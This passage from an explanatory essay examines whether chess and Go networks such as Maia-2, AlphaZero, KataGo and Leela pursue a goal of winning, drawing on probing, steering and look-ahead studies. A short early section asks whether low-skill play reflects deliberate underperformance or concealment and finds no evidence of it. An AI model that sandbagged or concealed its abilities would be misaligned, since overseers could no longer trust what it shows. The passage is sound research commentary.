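where $x$ is the original set of activations, $\hat x$ the version rebuilt from the features, and $\lVert H \rVert_0$ the number of active features. Because only a few features may be active at once, single features often correspond to recognisable concepts. Jiao and colleagues picked the features most closely associated with each concept, amplified them, and put the rebuilt activations back into Maia-2. Accuracy in the lowest band rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features. The probes read the concepts almost as before, with a mean change of less than one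 percentage point.

The size of the improvement partly reflects how the researchers chose the positions. Accuracy at the lowest setting was zero by definition, so the original 14.4% came entirely from the second-lowest setting, the other one in that band. Each retrained layer also dealt only with positions where the best move addressed its own concept. A layer trained on threats to e4 could learn to save the piece on e4 without judging whether that was the most urgent move. On positions for other concepts, the retrained layers generally did worse than the original. Even so, an output layer can only use information that reaches it, so the low-skill activations must contain enough information to pick much better moves.

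None of the 172 concepts is about the result of the game, and a network can represent that a rook is under attack without having any preference for saving it. The preference in the retrained version came from the researchers, who supplied the best move as the target. They could presumably have used the same activations to train a layer that always abandons the rook, and that would not prove a hidden wish to lose. These results therefore don't show that Maia-2 wants to win and holds itself back at low settings.

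Maia-2's training also suggests that its blunders don't come from suppressing a goal of winning. It learned to reproduce weak players' moves just as it learned to reproduce strong players' moves, so it was trained to blunder. To show a suppressed goal, researchers would have to find an internal state that represents winning, pushes towards better moves at the low setting, and is overridden by something else. Jiao and colleagues did not look for one, and they warn that their results do not show "deliberate concealment" in language models either.

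Maia-3, a newer network in the same series, represents the skill setting as a mixture of two learned sets of numbers, one for weak play and one for strong play, so raising the rating moves the input along a straight line. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied how this setting affects the computation in a version with eight layers of 16 attention heads, components that pass information between squares. Litman removed each head in turn, measured how much the score of a particular move changed, and used these changes to calculate the average depth of the heads that mattered.

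As the skill setting rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth for knight forks increased by 0.88 layers. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks it increased by 0.52 to 0.55, and for all four pieces it rose at each of the 18 steps. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every setting, while deeper heads contributed more as the setting rose. At 2500, two of these deeper heads accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks. High skill settings therefore seem to add later, more specialised processing to the early processing that low settings also use. This is compatible with Jiao and colleagues' results, since the facts about the board can remain readable while later layers do more with them.

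Litman notes a resemblance to people, who plan further ahead as they become better players. However, depth in a network is not the same as the number of moves considered in advance, and puzzles with checkmate in one, two and three moves showed similar shifts. The extra depth was also not limited to moves that help to win. Blunders shifted by 0.21 to 0.32 layers even as they became less probable, and quiet moves that threatened nothing also shifted. The main results come from one model size, although early tests on a smaller and a larger version agreed.

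### Predicting a player who wants to win

If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, a network that perfectly predicts a strong, determined player in every possible position has the same goal as the player, even if Butlin is right that such a copy is not an agent. The network defends and attacks when she would, and assuming that it is trying to win helps an opponent as much as assuming the same of her.

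The reply is correct about the imaginary network, but real imitators learn from many players, in a limited range of positions, and the average of those players' move probabilities may not match any one player's policy. The averaged policy can give some probability to the first move of one plan and some to the first move of another, and only the moves already played constrain which plan follows. Maia-3's best version matches 57.1% of human moves. Even a perfect predictor would score below 100%, because different people play different moves in the same position, so this figure doesn't show how far Maia-3 is from perfect prediction.

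A perfect prediction would also include the player's mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure allows for imperfect pursuit of a goal by assuming some randomness, but human errors are not random. The pursuer it assumes may choose badly, but never gives a worse move more probability than a better one. At its lowest rating setting, Maia-2 often ranks one particular blunder above every good move. The goal "play as someone with this rating would" predicts that blunder and still fits when the setting changes. "Try to win" fits well mainly at the higher settings and in ordinary positions, where strong players usually choose good moves and the two goals usually lead to the same move.

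Badanin's CHSM8 shows how readily other aims can replace winning. After training the network on human games, Badanin trained it further on games paired with descriptions of the players' style, so that it would follow written instructions. Asked to castle queenside and attack with its pawns, it castled queenside in 94% of its games against Stockfish, compared with 13% before. Asked to attack at all costs and sacrifice material, it gives up pieces without a plan and loses to an accurate engine. Badanin cautions that the loss of strength cannot distinguish faithful attacking play from bad play. Because the extra training also rewarded following the description, the experiment does not reveal what the network aimed at beforehand. But the same weights can produce moves towards quite different ends depending on the text they receive, which is easier to explain if the network learned from human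 games how various people play than if it learned a fixed goal of its own.

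## Where the goal of winning sits in a system trained by self-play

AlphaZero consists of a value estimate, a policy and a tree search, and the result of the game plays a different role in each. This complicates the case of self-play, which looks easier than imitation because training depends on who wins.

### The value estimate, the policy and the search

The value estimate is a forecast, and training penalizes it equally for rating a lost position as won and for rating a won position as lost. Its accuracy is no more evidence of a wish to win than a weather forecaster's accuracy is evidence of a wish for storms. The forecasts do affect which moves the program plays, and therefore which games it learns from later. But each update treats the recorded positions and results as fixed, so no update rewards the value estimate for causing a win.

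This arrangement can leave a mistaken forecast uncorrected. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, reports that when the first evaluation of a good move was too low, the search stopped visiting the move, so its evaluation stayed too low. KataGo therefore forces extra visits during training. Once the search has visited a move with policy probability $P$, the move gets at least $\sqrt{2PN}$ of the $N$ visits, so a 1% move gets at least 4 visits out of 800.

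The policy learns to imitate the search by matching the share of visits the search gives each move. (For KataGo, Wu first subtracts forced visits that didn't reveal a good move.) If the search looked for ways to lose instead, the same training would produce a policy for losing.

Some of the policy's preferences have little to do with winning and are better described as habits than goals. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared four separate training runs on a position from the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Black has two main replies there, a knight move and a pawn move, which many experts consider equally good. Two of the networks gave the knight move probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%, while the other two gave the pawn move 89.2% and 85.8%. Such preferences may last because of how the search formula works. Wu points out that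 when all moves look equally good, the search visits them roughly in proportion to the probabilities the policy already gives them. The policy then trains on those visits, so nothing evens out a preference that arose by chance.

The program's preference for winning is in its search. Programmers wrote the rule that favours moves with high average values, and reversing the sign of those values would steer the program towards defeat, just as it would with the hand-written engine. The program would probably lose clumsily, because the policy would still favour good moves and the value estimate would still be based on both sides playing to win.

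The search favours moves with a high *predicted* result, and it gets the actual result from the rules only when it reaches the end of a game. If the value estimate greatly overrated extra pawns, the whole program would collect pawns skilfully and lose games by doing so, and an observer might reasonably conclude that pawns were its goal.

In the full program, the preference for winning is built in, and training supplies the knowledge of which positions and moves lead to a win. The program meets the definition of a represented goal about as clearly as the hand-written chess engine does, because its value estimate represents an outcome and the search uses that estimate to choose moves. With the search switched off, the policy alone chooses moves, and whatever preference for winning it has comes from copying the search. The policy can't use the value estimate directly, because AlphaZero's network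 computes the two outputs separately after 20 shared layers. The shared layers might still compute something that guides the policy in the same way.

### A policy trained directly on results

AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning stage put the preference for winning into the policy network itself. The network played those training games without search, and reversing the sign of the reward would have trained it to lose.

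| Part | Training target | How the result reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value estimate | the result of the game | as the quantity to predict |
| AlphaZero's policy | the search's visit shares | only through the search |
| Tree search | none | in the hand-written rule for choosing moves |
| AlphaGo's reinforcement-learned policy | more of the moves that won, fewer of those that lost | as a multiplier on each update |

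Of these four parts, AlphaGo's policy has most plausibly learned the goal of winning, but it is also the most vulnerable to goal misgeneralisation. A win reinforces every move the policy made in that game, including the bad ones, and only averaging over many games separates the moves that helped from those that were merely present in won games. The *CoinRun* agents' policies were also trained on reward, and they learned to run to the right. In AlphaZero, by contrast, a search checks the policy's suggested moves during every training game against forecasts of the result, and against the rules when the game is close to ending.

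### Half-point wins

A program that pursues exactly the goal its designers intended can still appear to pursue a different one. Suppose that late in a game of Go, a program can choose between a move that wins by half a point with 99% probability and one that wins by 20 points with 95% probability. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the expected results are 0.98 and 0.90, so the program chooses the first move.

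This looks careless to people, especially if the program gives up a few points on every move until its lead is almost gone. People sensibly value a large lead because it protects them against their own later mistakes. The program's estimate already allows for mistakes, at least those a copy of itself would make.

For most of a game, "win by as much as possible" predicts such a program's moves quite well, since larger leads are usually safer. It predicts different moves from "win" only when the program can give up points to make a win safer. Human experts also do this, to a lesser degree. Wu remarks that strong players in many strategy games choose simple options when they are winning and look for complications when they are losing.

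A program of this kind can also appear to give up when every move leaves it with almost no chance of winning, because its forecasts for a stubborn defence and a pointless move are then nearly the same.

### KataGo's score term

Wu gave KataGo some preference for points, to make it more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. Its search maximises the expected value of

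$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

where $x$ is the final score difference, $b$ is the width of the board and $x_0$ is the score that the network expects when the search begins. The first term is the usual +1 or −1. The second rises with the score but flattens out far from $x_0$, so the program has a reason to take small, likely gains without chasing unlikely large ones. Wu set $c$ to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training.

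Take the same two moves on a 19-by-19 board, with $c$ at 0.4 and an expected score of 10 points. Assume that each move, when it fails, loses by as much as it would have won. The safe move is worth $0.98 - 0.12 = 0.86$, and the ambitious one $0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00$. KataGo would therefore play for the 20 points, and in this example it would keep doing so until the chance of winning that way fell to roughly 90%. (KataGo approximates the possible scores with a bell curve, so its own figures would differ slightly.)

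The score term doesn't make KataGo rank a loss above a narrow win, because both parts of the formula rise with the score. If KataGo could calculate every consequence of its moves, the highest-scoring move would also win whenever a win existed, and the score term would only affect which winning move it played. The term leads KataGo to give up some chance of winning for more points because KataGo is uncertain about how its moves will turn out.

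The centre $x_0$ also moves with each new search. When KataGo predicts a 20-point win, raising the margin to 25 counts for more than twice as much as it would with the centre at zero. So no single ranking of final scores describes what KataGo pursues throughout a game.

Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. These predictions speed up learning because the result alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. Predicting the score does not by itself change the goal, but Wu's account of the search includes the predicted score. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which studies how to attack KataGo, instead describes all such extra outputs as unused in actual play. That is true of one of them, a prediction of the opponent's next move. The score's role in the search matters when interpreting KataGo's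 moves, because it means the code does not quite specify winning as the only goal.

The score term also affects training. KataGo plays its training games to the end without resigning, and Wu notes that playing for points gives it something to learn even after the winner is clear. Because the policy copies the search, it also learns to favour points, a preference that a programmer first wrote by hand.

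### What probes find in AlphaZero

Any human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network must have come from self-play. McGrath and colleagues looked for them with linear probes. They trained the chess network for a million steps, saved copies along the way, and ran each copy without search on positions from 100,000 human games. The concepts included the components of the hand-written scoring rule in the chess engine Stockfish 8, and 116 others that they programmed themselves. For each concept, they trained a separate probe at every layer of every saved copy.

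For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved rapidly. In later networks, accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score, according to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer preprint of the same study. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Some concepts, many of them to do with pawns, were hard to read at any point.

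The researchers then tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from a list of concepts, using

$$\hat v = \tanh(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + b)$$

where each $c_i$ is a concept's value in the position and each $w_i$ shows how much the concept contributes to the prediction. With only the differences in the number of each piece as inputs, the weights settled near the conventional values of the pieces after 128,000 steps. With broader concepts, material and space received clear weights by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps, and their weights became substantial from about 32,000.

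The games themselves changed in a similar order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied matches between saved versions without having seen the other results. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed mainly to a better grasp of material. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss. Kramnik thought the earlier version underestimated attacks on its king and long-term sacrifices.

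Throughout training, AlphaZero's search looked for moves with the highest predicted result, but its predictions changed. A spectator might therefore say that it wanted material early in training and wanted to attack later. An apparent attachment to material can be a mistaken prediction about what wins.

### Readable concepts and used concepts

A probe that reads "Black's queen can be captured" from a network's activations may be detecting a different feature that usually occurs with that fact. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out if the two also occur together there. The analysis of the value estimate has the same limitation. Players with more material usually win, so an accurate value estimate will be correlated with material however the network computes that estimate.

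The network may also compute a fact for one purpose and then discard it. Imbalance, a Stockfish score for combinations of pieces, could be read from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last shared layer, and it contributed almost nothing to predicting the value estimate. The 2021 preprint suggests that such facts may be intermediate steps in other calculations, or that later layers store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Failure to find a concept in a layer is therefore also weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

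To test whether the network uses a concept, researchers have to intervene. Changing the position is awkward because facts about a chess position depend on each other. Suppose a queen can capture another queen but is pinned, so that moving it would expose its own king. Editing the board to change one of these facts will usually change several others. Researchers can edit the activations instead, as Karvonen did when he deleted pieces from a language model's internal representation of the board. According to the preprint, this may put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, causing its later layers to produce nonsense.

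A successful probe for who is winning would add little, since AlphaZero is trained to predict the result anyway, as are some of the imitators. The useful finding would be that this information affects the policy, which McGrath and colleagues' probes don't test.

### Concepts taught to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't already have. They assumed that every plan ultimately serves the game's result, but that plans for similar positions share smaller aims, such as improving the placement of a piece.

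Their method starts from the search. For a given position, they took the line of play that the search preferred, and another line that it had considered and rated lower. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations, using as few non-zero numbers as possible, that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ are the activations along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ those along the other. A direction like this marks something that increases when the program follows its plan. (With the inequality reversed, it marks something that the plan avoids.)

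Most of these directions were of little use, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the final version on positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the directions. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining directions because these could be described at least as well from human games as from AlphaZero's own.

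Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, where a correct answer was the move AlphaZero chose. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. There were only four players, and some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

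In one puzzle, White's bishop attacks, then retreats on the next move to a square it could have reached immediately. The detour provokes Black into advancing a pawn, which weakens the black king's position. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, worth about six points against the queen's nine, and still have the better game. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. A program that pursued material for its own sake would be unlikely to play this way.

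These concepts are more closely linked to the choice of moves than human labels are, because the method derives them from lines that the search preferred. The link is still a correlation. The teaching experiments show that the positions a direction picks out have something learnable in common, but not that AlphaZero chooses its moves because of that direction.

Schut and colleagues also suggest that AlphaZero differs from people because it is trained to play optimally, whereas people compete and exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time. "Optimally" slightly overstates what AlphaZero learns by playing copies of itself, but it gains nothing in that training from setting a trap that only a tired human would fall into.

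### Mixing human play with the pursuit of a win

Designers can also combine the two aims on purpose. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that a network trained on human games gives to move $a$, and let $Q(a)$ be the predicted result. One can ask for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ departs from human play, and $\lambda$ sets the price of departing. The solution is

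$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose one move 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the moves have winning chances of 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. At $\lambda = 1$ the weights are $0.8$ and $0.2\,e^{0.1} \approx 0.22$ (after dividing both by the same factor), so the policy plays the better move about 22% of the time, only slightly more often than people do. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the better move's weight rises to $0.2\,e^{2} \approx 1.48$ and its probability to about 65%. The two moves are equally likely when $\lambda$ is about 0.07. As $\lambda$ falls, the policy shifts gradually from imitating people to playing to win. Even at $\lambda = 0.05$, staying closer to human play leaves its winning chance 3.5 percentage points lower than if it always chose the better move.

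Ordinary tree search does something similar. It approximately maximises the predicted result minus a penalty for departing from the policy it started with, an earlier finding that Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) draw on in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. The penalty measures the divergence in the other direction, so the formula differs, but it gives almost the same percentages in the two-move example. A large search constant $c$ keeps the program close to the starting policy, and a small one makes the choice depend mostly on the predicted results. More searching also weakens the policy's influence, because after $N$ total visits the bonus for a move visited in proportion to its policy probability is about $c/\sqrt{N}$. With $c$ at 1.5, that is 0.15 after 100 visits and 0.015 after 10,000. AlphaGo's search used a policy trained on human games, so AlphaGo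 was already a mixture of this kind, though weighted heavily towards winning.

Jacob and colleagues added a short search of 50 simulations to networks trained on human games and measured how often the program's top choice matched the human move. For chess they used three of the original Maia networks, and for Go they used a network they had trained on professional games.

| Players predicted | Network alone | $c=5$ | $c=2$ | $c=0.5$ |
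|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made the programs better at predicting people's moves, and with some settings they also won more than 90% of games against the network alone. The gains in prediction were about one percentage point at most, but well beyond the standard error of roughly 0.1. They were larger for stronger chess players, who presumably calculate further ahead. This supports the premise that people choose moves in order to win. It also suggests that imitation training had left something out, since a network that had fully learned to pursue a win as the players do should have gained little from searching for one. Too much weight on winning, though,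 made the programs worse at matching human moves.

A program can win at chess and Go without playing like a human, but winning at Diplomacy can require human-like play. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map, move at the same time, and need one another's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why self-play alone fails in Diplomacy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. When several players must cooperate, there may be many workable sets of conventions, and copies of one program can settle on a set that no human uses. An earlier self-play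 agent called DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player game it played poorly with agents other than itself. Winning against copies of itself is a different goal for an agent in this game from winning in general, and unlimited training would not remove the difference.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore used the human-weighted rule during self-play. Their agent, Diplodocus, models the other players with a range of $\lambda$ values, some high, and plays with a low $\lambda$ itself. It predicts roughly human behaviour from them and searches for moves that do well against that behaviour. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

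DORA did better against human-like players when it began unrestricted self-play from a policy trained to imitate human games, but its play still drifted away from human conventions. The penalty has to stay in place during self-play, because without it nothing in the training rewards the program for playing in a way that people can cooperate with.

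## Planning inside the network and stored patterns

AlphaZero's search is clearly a form of planning, because it tries out moves and compares where they lead. Without the search, only the network remains. Nobody wrote a planning procedure into the network, but training may have produced one. If so, the network would have a model of what its own actions would lead to, which is part of what the strictest accounts of goals require.

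*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning independently of how a system is built. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions. A system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when choosing its actions.

The alternative is a large collection of stored patterns, or heuristics, each triggered by the current position. One might favour any knight move that attacks two valuable pieces at once, without calculating what happens next. Thousands of such rules added together might produce very good play. Jenner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks of Leela's general type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations.

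Planning and stored rules about the current position would both produce the knight sacrifice on g6, but only planning requires the network to represent the rook's later move to h4. If the network is planning, disturbing that representation should make the sacrifice less likely.

Playing strength can't settle the matter. Leela's network plays well without search, but the imaginary lookup table would play better still without planning anything.

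### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so in the g6 puzzle the knight sacrifice is the first move, the pawn capture the second and the rook's checkmate the third. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a best line of at least three moves. To remove puzzles solvable with simple patterns, they used a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They dropped a puzzle if this network gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the solver had to find, or if the full-sized network gave any of those moves less than 50%. They also dropped puzzles where the weak network gave the opponent's reply less than 50%, since the reply then might not be forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

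Activation patching requires an altered copy of each puzzle. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept only changes that made the winning move a bad one according to the strong network's output but hardly affected the weak network's output. Simple patterns usually don't capture why such a change matters. The researchers then patched the strong network one square and one layer at a time.

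The researchers measured the effect in log odds, which for a move with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In layer 10 of the network's 15, disturbing the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They compared this with the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the square where the first move lands. That effect averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

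The important square changes with depth. In the g6 puzzle, the altered square, h6, matters most in the early layers because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers the rook's future square, h4, becomes important, and in the last layers the knight's square, g6, matters most.

Information about h4 therefore has to reach g6, and Jenner and colleagues found one of the routes. Each attention head has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ numbers that set how much information each square takes from every other. In head 12 of layer 12, the number that links the first move's square to the third move's square is often large. Setting this number to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

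Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers found 22 heads whose connections follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry the information that it attacks the king from there. When the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's square in the heads for the piece making that move, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking information in the heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect.

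Finally, they trained a probe to read off where the third move would land. It scores every square $y$ by combining the activations $h_y$ there with the activations at the first move's square, $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

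Stored rules could explain the patching result, but a collection of rules general enough to do so would at some point amount to look-ahead. A rule such as "a knight sacrifice on g6 is good if a rook can reach h4" would also make h4 important. To produce the same pattern across 22,500 varied puzzles, however, the network would need a great many such rules, along with heads that trace each piece's moves from squares it has not yet reached.

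The experiments do not show how often the network works this way. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, and they discarded most of the original set because the small network solved it easily. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent immediately captures the piece that made the winning move, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. The study also did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which it would need to do to choose between plans.

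*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work on both points. In longer puzzles, disturbing the square of the fifth move often lowered the probability of the correct first move. A probe could read the seventh move's square with low accuracy, but better than on a random network. The network's look-ahead seems to extend about this far.

Cruz also built a set of 609 puzzles to study alternative lines. Disturbing the squares that matter for one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both.

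Cruz's results also show how much the mechanism varies between kinds of position. Head 12 of layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that just moved and play then shifts to another square. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Some heads also behave differently when checkmate is near. The network seems to have several specialised mechanisms for looking ahead, and may have none for many quiet positions.

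According to Jenner and colleagues, this network was trained on the results of searches that an earlier Leela model had run. Like Butlin's perfect imitator, it learned to copy a system that responds to consequences. Its look-ahead is therefore evidence that imitation, as well as training by reward, can produce such a mechanism, at least when the system being copied is a tree search.

### Winning moves that the last layer discards

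Finding look-ahead in a network does not show that look-ahead determines the network's moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the same Leela network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2026) and found thousands of positions where look-ahead apparently does not determine the move.

Sandmann and colleagues mainly used the logit lens. Leela's policy head, which turns activations into move probabilities, normally runs only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it after earlier layers to show what the policy would be if the remaining layers added nothing. Leela's layers also rescale the activations, so the researchers set the later layers' contributions to zero but kept the rescaling.

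Policies read in this way play recognisable chess. In a tournament between them, the policy taken from the input alone was rated 351. The rating rose to 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after layer 13, the second-to-last layer. The complete network was rated 2,268.

In one puzzle, Black uses the same idea as in the sacrifice on g6, giving up a knight on g3 so that a rook can give checkmate on the h-file. Queen moves rate highest from the input alone, and captures rate highest after the first few layers. After layer 9 the top move is a check that loses the queen, and after layer 12 it is a rook move that is too slow. After the last layer, the knight sacrifice has a probability of 88%.

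In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the winning move ranks highest in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 that the network solved, using essentially the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required that the network find each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles and involves a sacrifice in 87.3%. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead of the winning one.

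Look-ahead still works in these positions. Disturbing the third move's square has an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct move, and the connection in head 12 of layer 12 still matters. Probes predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

Some of the middle layers' successes could still be luck, because those layers tend to rank captures and checks highly in general. About three-quarters of the solutions begin with a capture and about three-quarters with a check (many first moves are both). To find out how much depends on look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the right move first. Cutting the one connection in head 12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections.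 Cutting a similar connection in another head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. Information can reach the first move's square in other ways, so these figures are lower bounds. Look-ahead probably accounts for a good share of the intermediate solutions, but the experiment does not show that it accounts for all of them.

### A preference for safe moves

To find out what the later layers favour, the researchers used the scores for king safety, threats and other concepts from Stockfish 8, as McGrath and colleagues had done with AlphaZero. For a concept $c$ and a layer $\ell$, they calculated

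$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the position, $s_m$ the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ the probability that the layer's policy gives the move. The result is the average change in the concept if one picks moves from that layer's policy. Over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured threatening the opponent. The later layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

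Sandmann and colleagues then tested whether this shift causes the forgetting. They calculated which change to the activations would make the final policy give more weight to the opponent's threats, and moved the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting.

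This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors. But with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than uncover answers the network already had. Puzzles usually require aggressive play, and 98.3% of the forgotten ones begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so almost any push towards such moves should help. Sandmann and colleagues found that concepts linked to such moves did tend to steer better, but three of the four safety concepts still worked clearly better than that link would predict. How the network implements the preference remains unknown.

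The training objective did not reward these mistakes. When the researchers ran Leela's original training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move and ranked that move first in 99.4% of cases. If such positions had occurred in training, the policy would have learned to play the right move. The network presumably learned a preference that suits ordinary positions and misapplies it in these unusual ones.

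### Looking for the goal in a divided network

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value estimate gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network prefers. This may seem to show that the middle layers have a goal of winning and that the last layer suppresses it.

But that comparison uses two later positions, each with a move already played. In the puzzle position itself, the value estimate does not see the win either:

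| Average value estimate | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the solution's first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

The estimate is close to what one gets by averaging over the moves the policy would play:

$$V(s) \approx \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s_m)$$

In the forgotten puzzles, the sum on the right gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The policy gives the correct move a probability of 16.9%, and the chance of winning after it is 75.7%, so that move contributes 12.8 percentage points to the sum. The estimate is therefore low largely because the policy will probably miss the win. The policy and the value estimate are consistent with each other, and neither indicates that the network recognizes a won position and then fails to play the winning move.

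The network's preference for safe moves in these puzzles looks more like a useful rule applied too widely than a separate aim. Safe play is usually a good way to win. The last layer raises the network's rating from 1,670 to 2,268 and, in all but 7.3% of the solved puzzles, brings the policy closer to what the training search would recommend. A purely behavioural view of goals counts only the final output, though, and "play safe" predicts many of these moves better than "win". The errors might even seem to fit the definition of goal misgeneralisation, because a small change to the activations is enough to make the network solve most of the puzzles it gets wrong.

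The middle layers are no better a guide to the network's goal. In other positions they favour captures and checks that lose, and treating those moves as what the network really wants would imply that it often wants to give away its queen. Sandmann and colleagues show that the network contains the information needed to produce a winning move, but they did not look for an internal state that represents winning and favours that move because it wins.

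In the full program, the search can override the last layer's choice because it compares the positions that follow each move. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the right first move, by the number of positions it may search. The second row uses a policy read from the second-to-last layer.

| Policy read from | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
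| Last layer | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 99.3% |

With enough search, the two policies lead to nearly the same moves, so the preference for safety mainly slows the engine down. When a network is used without search, nothing corrects for that preference.

### Plans in a box-pushing agent

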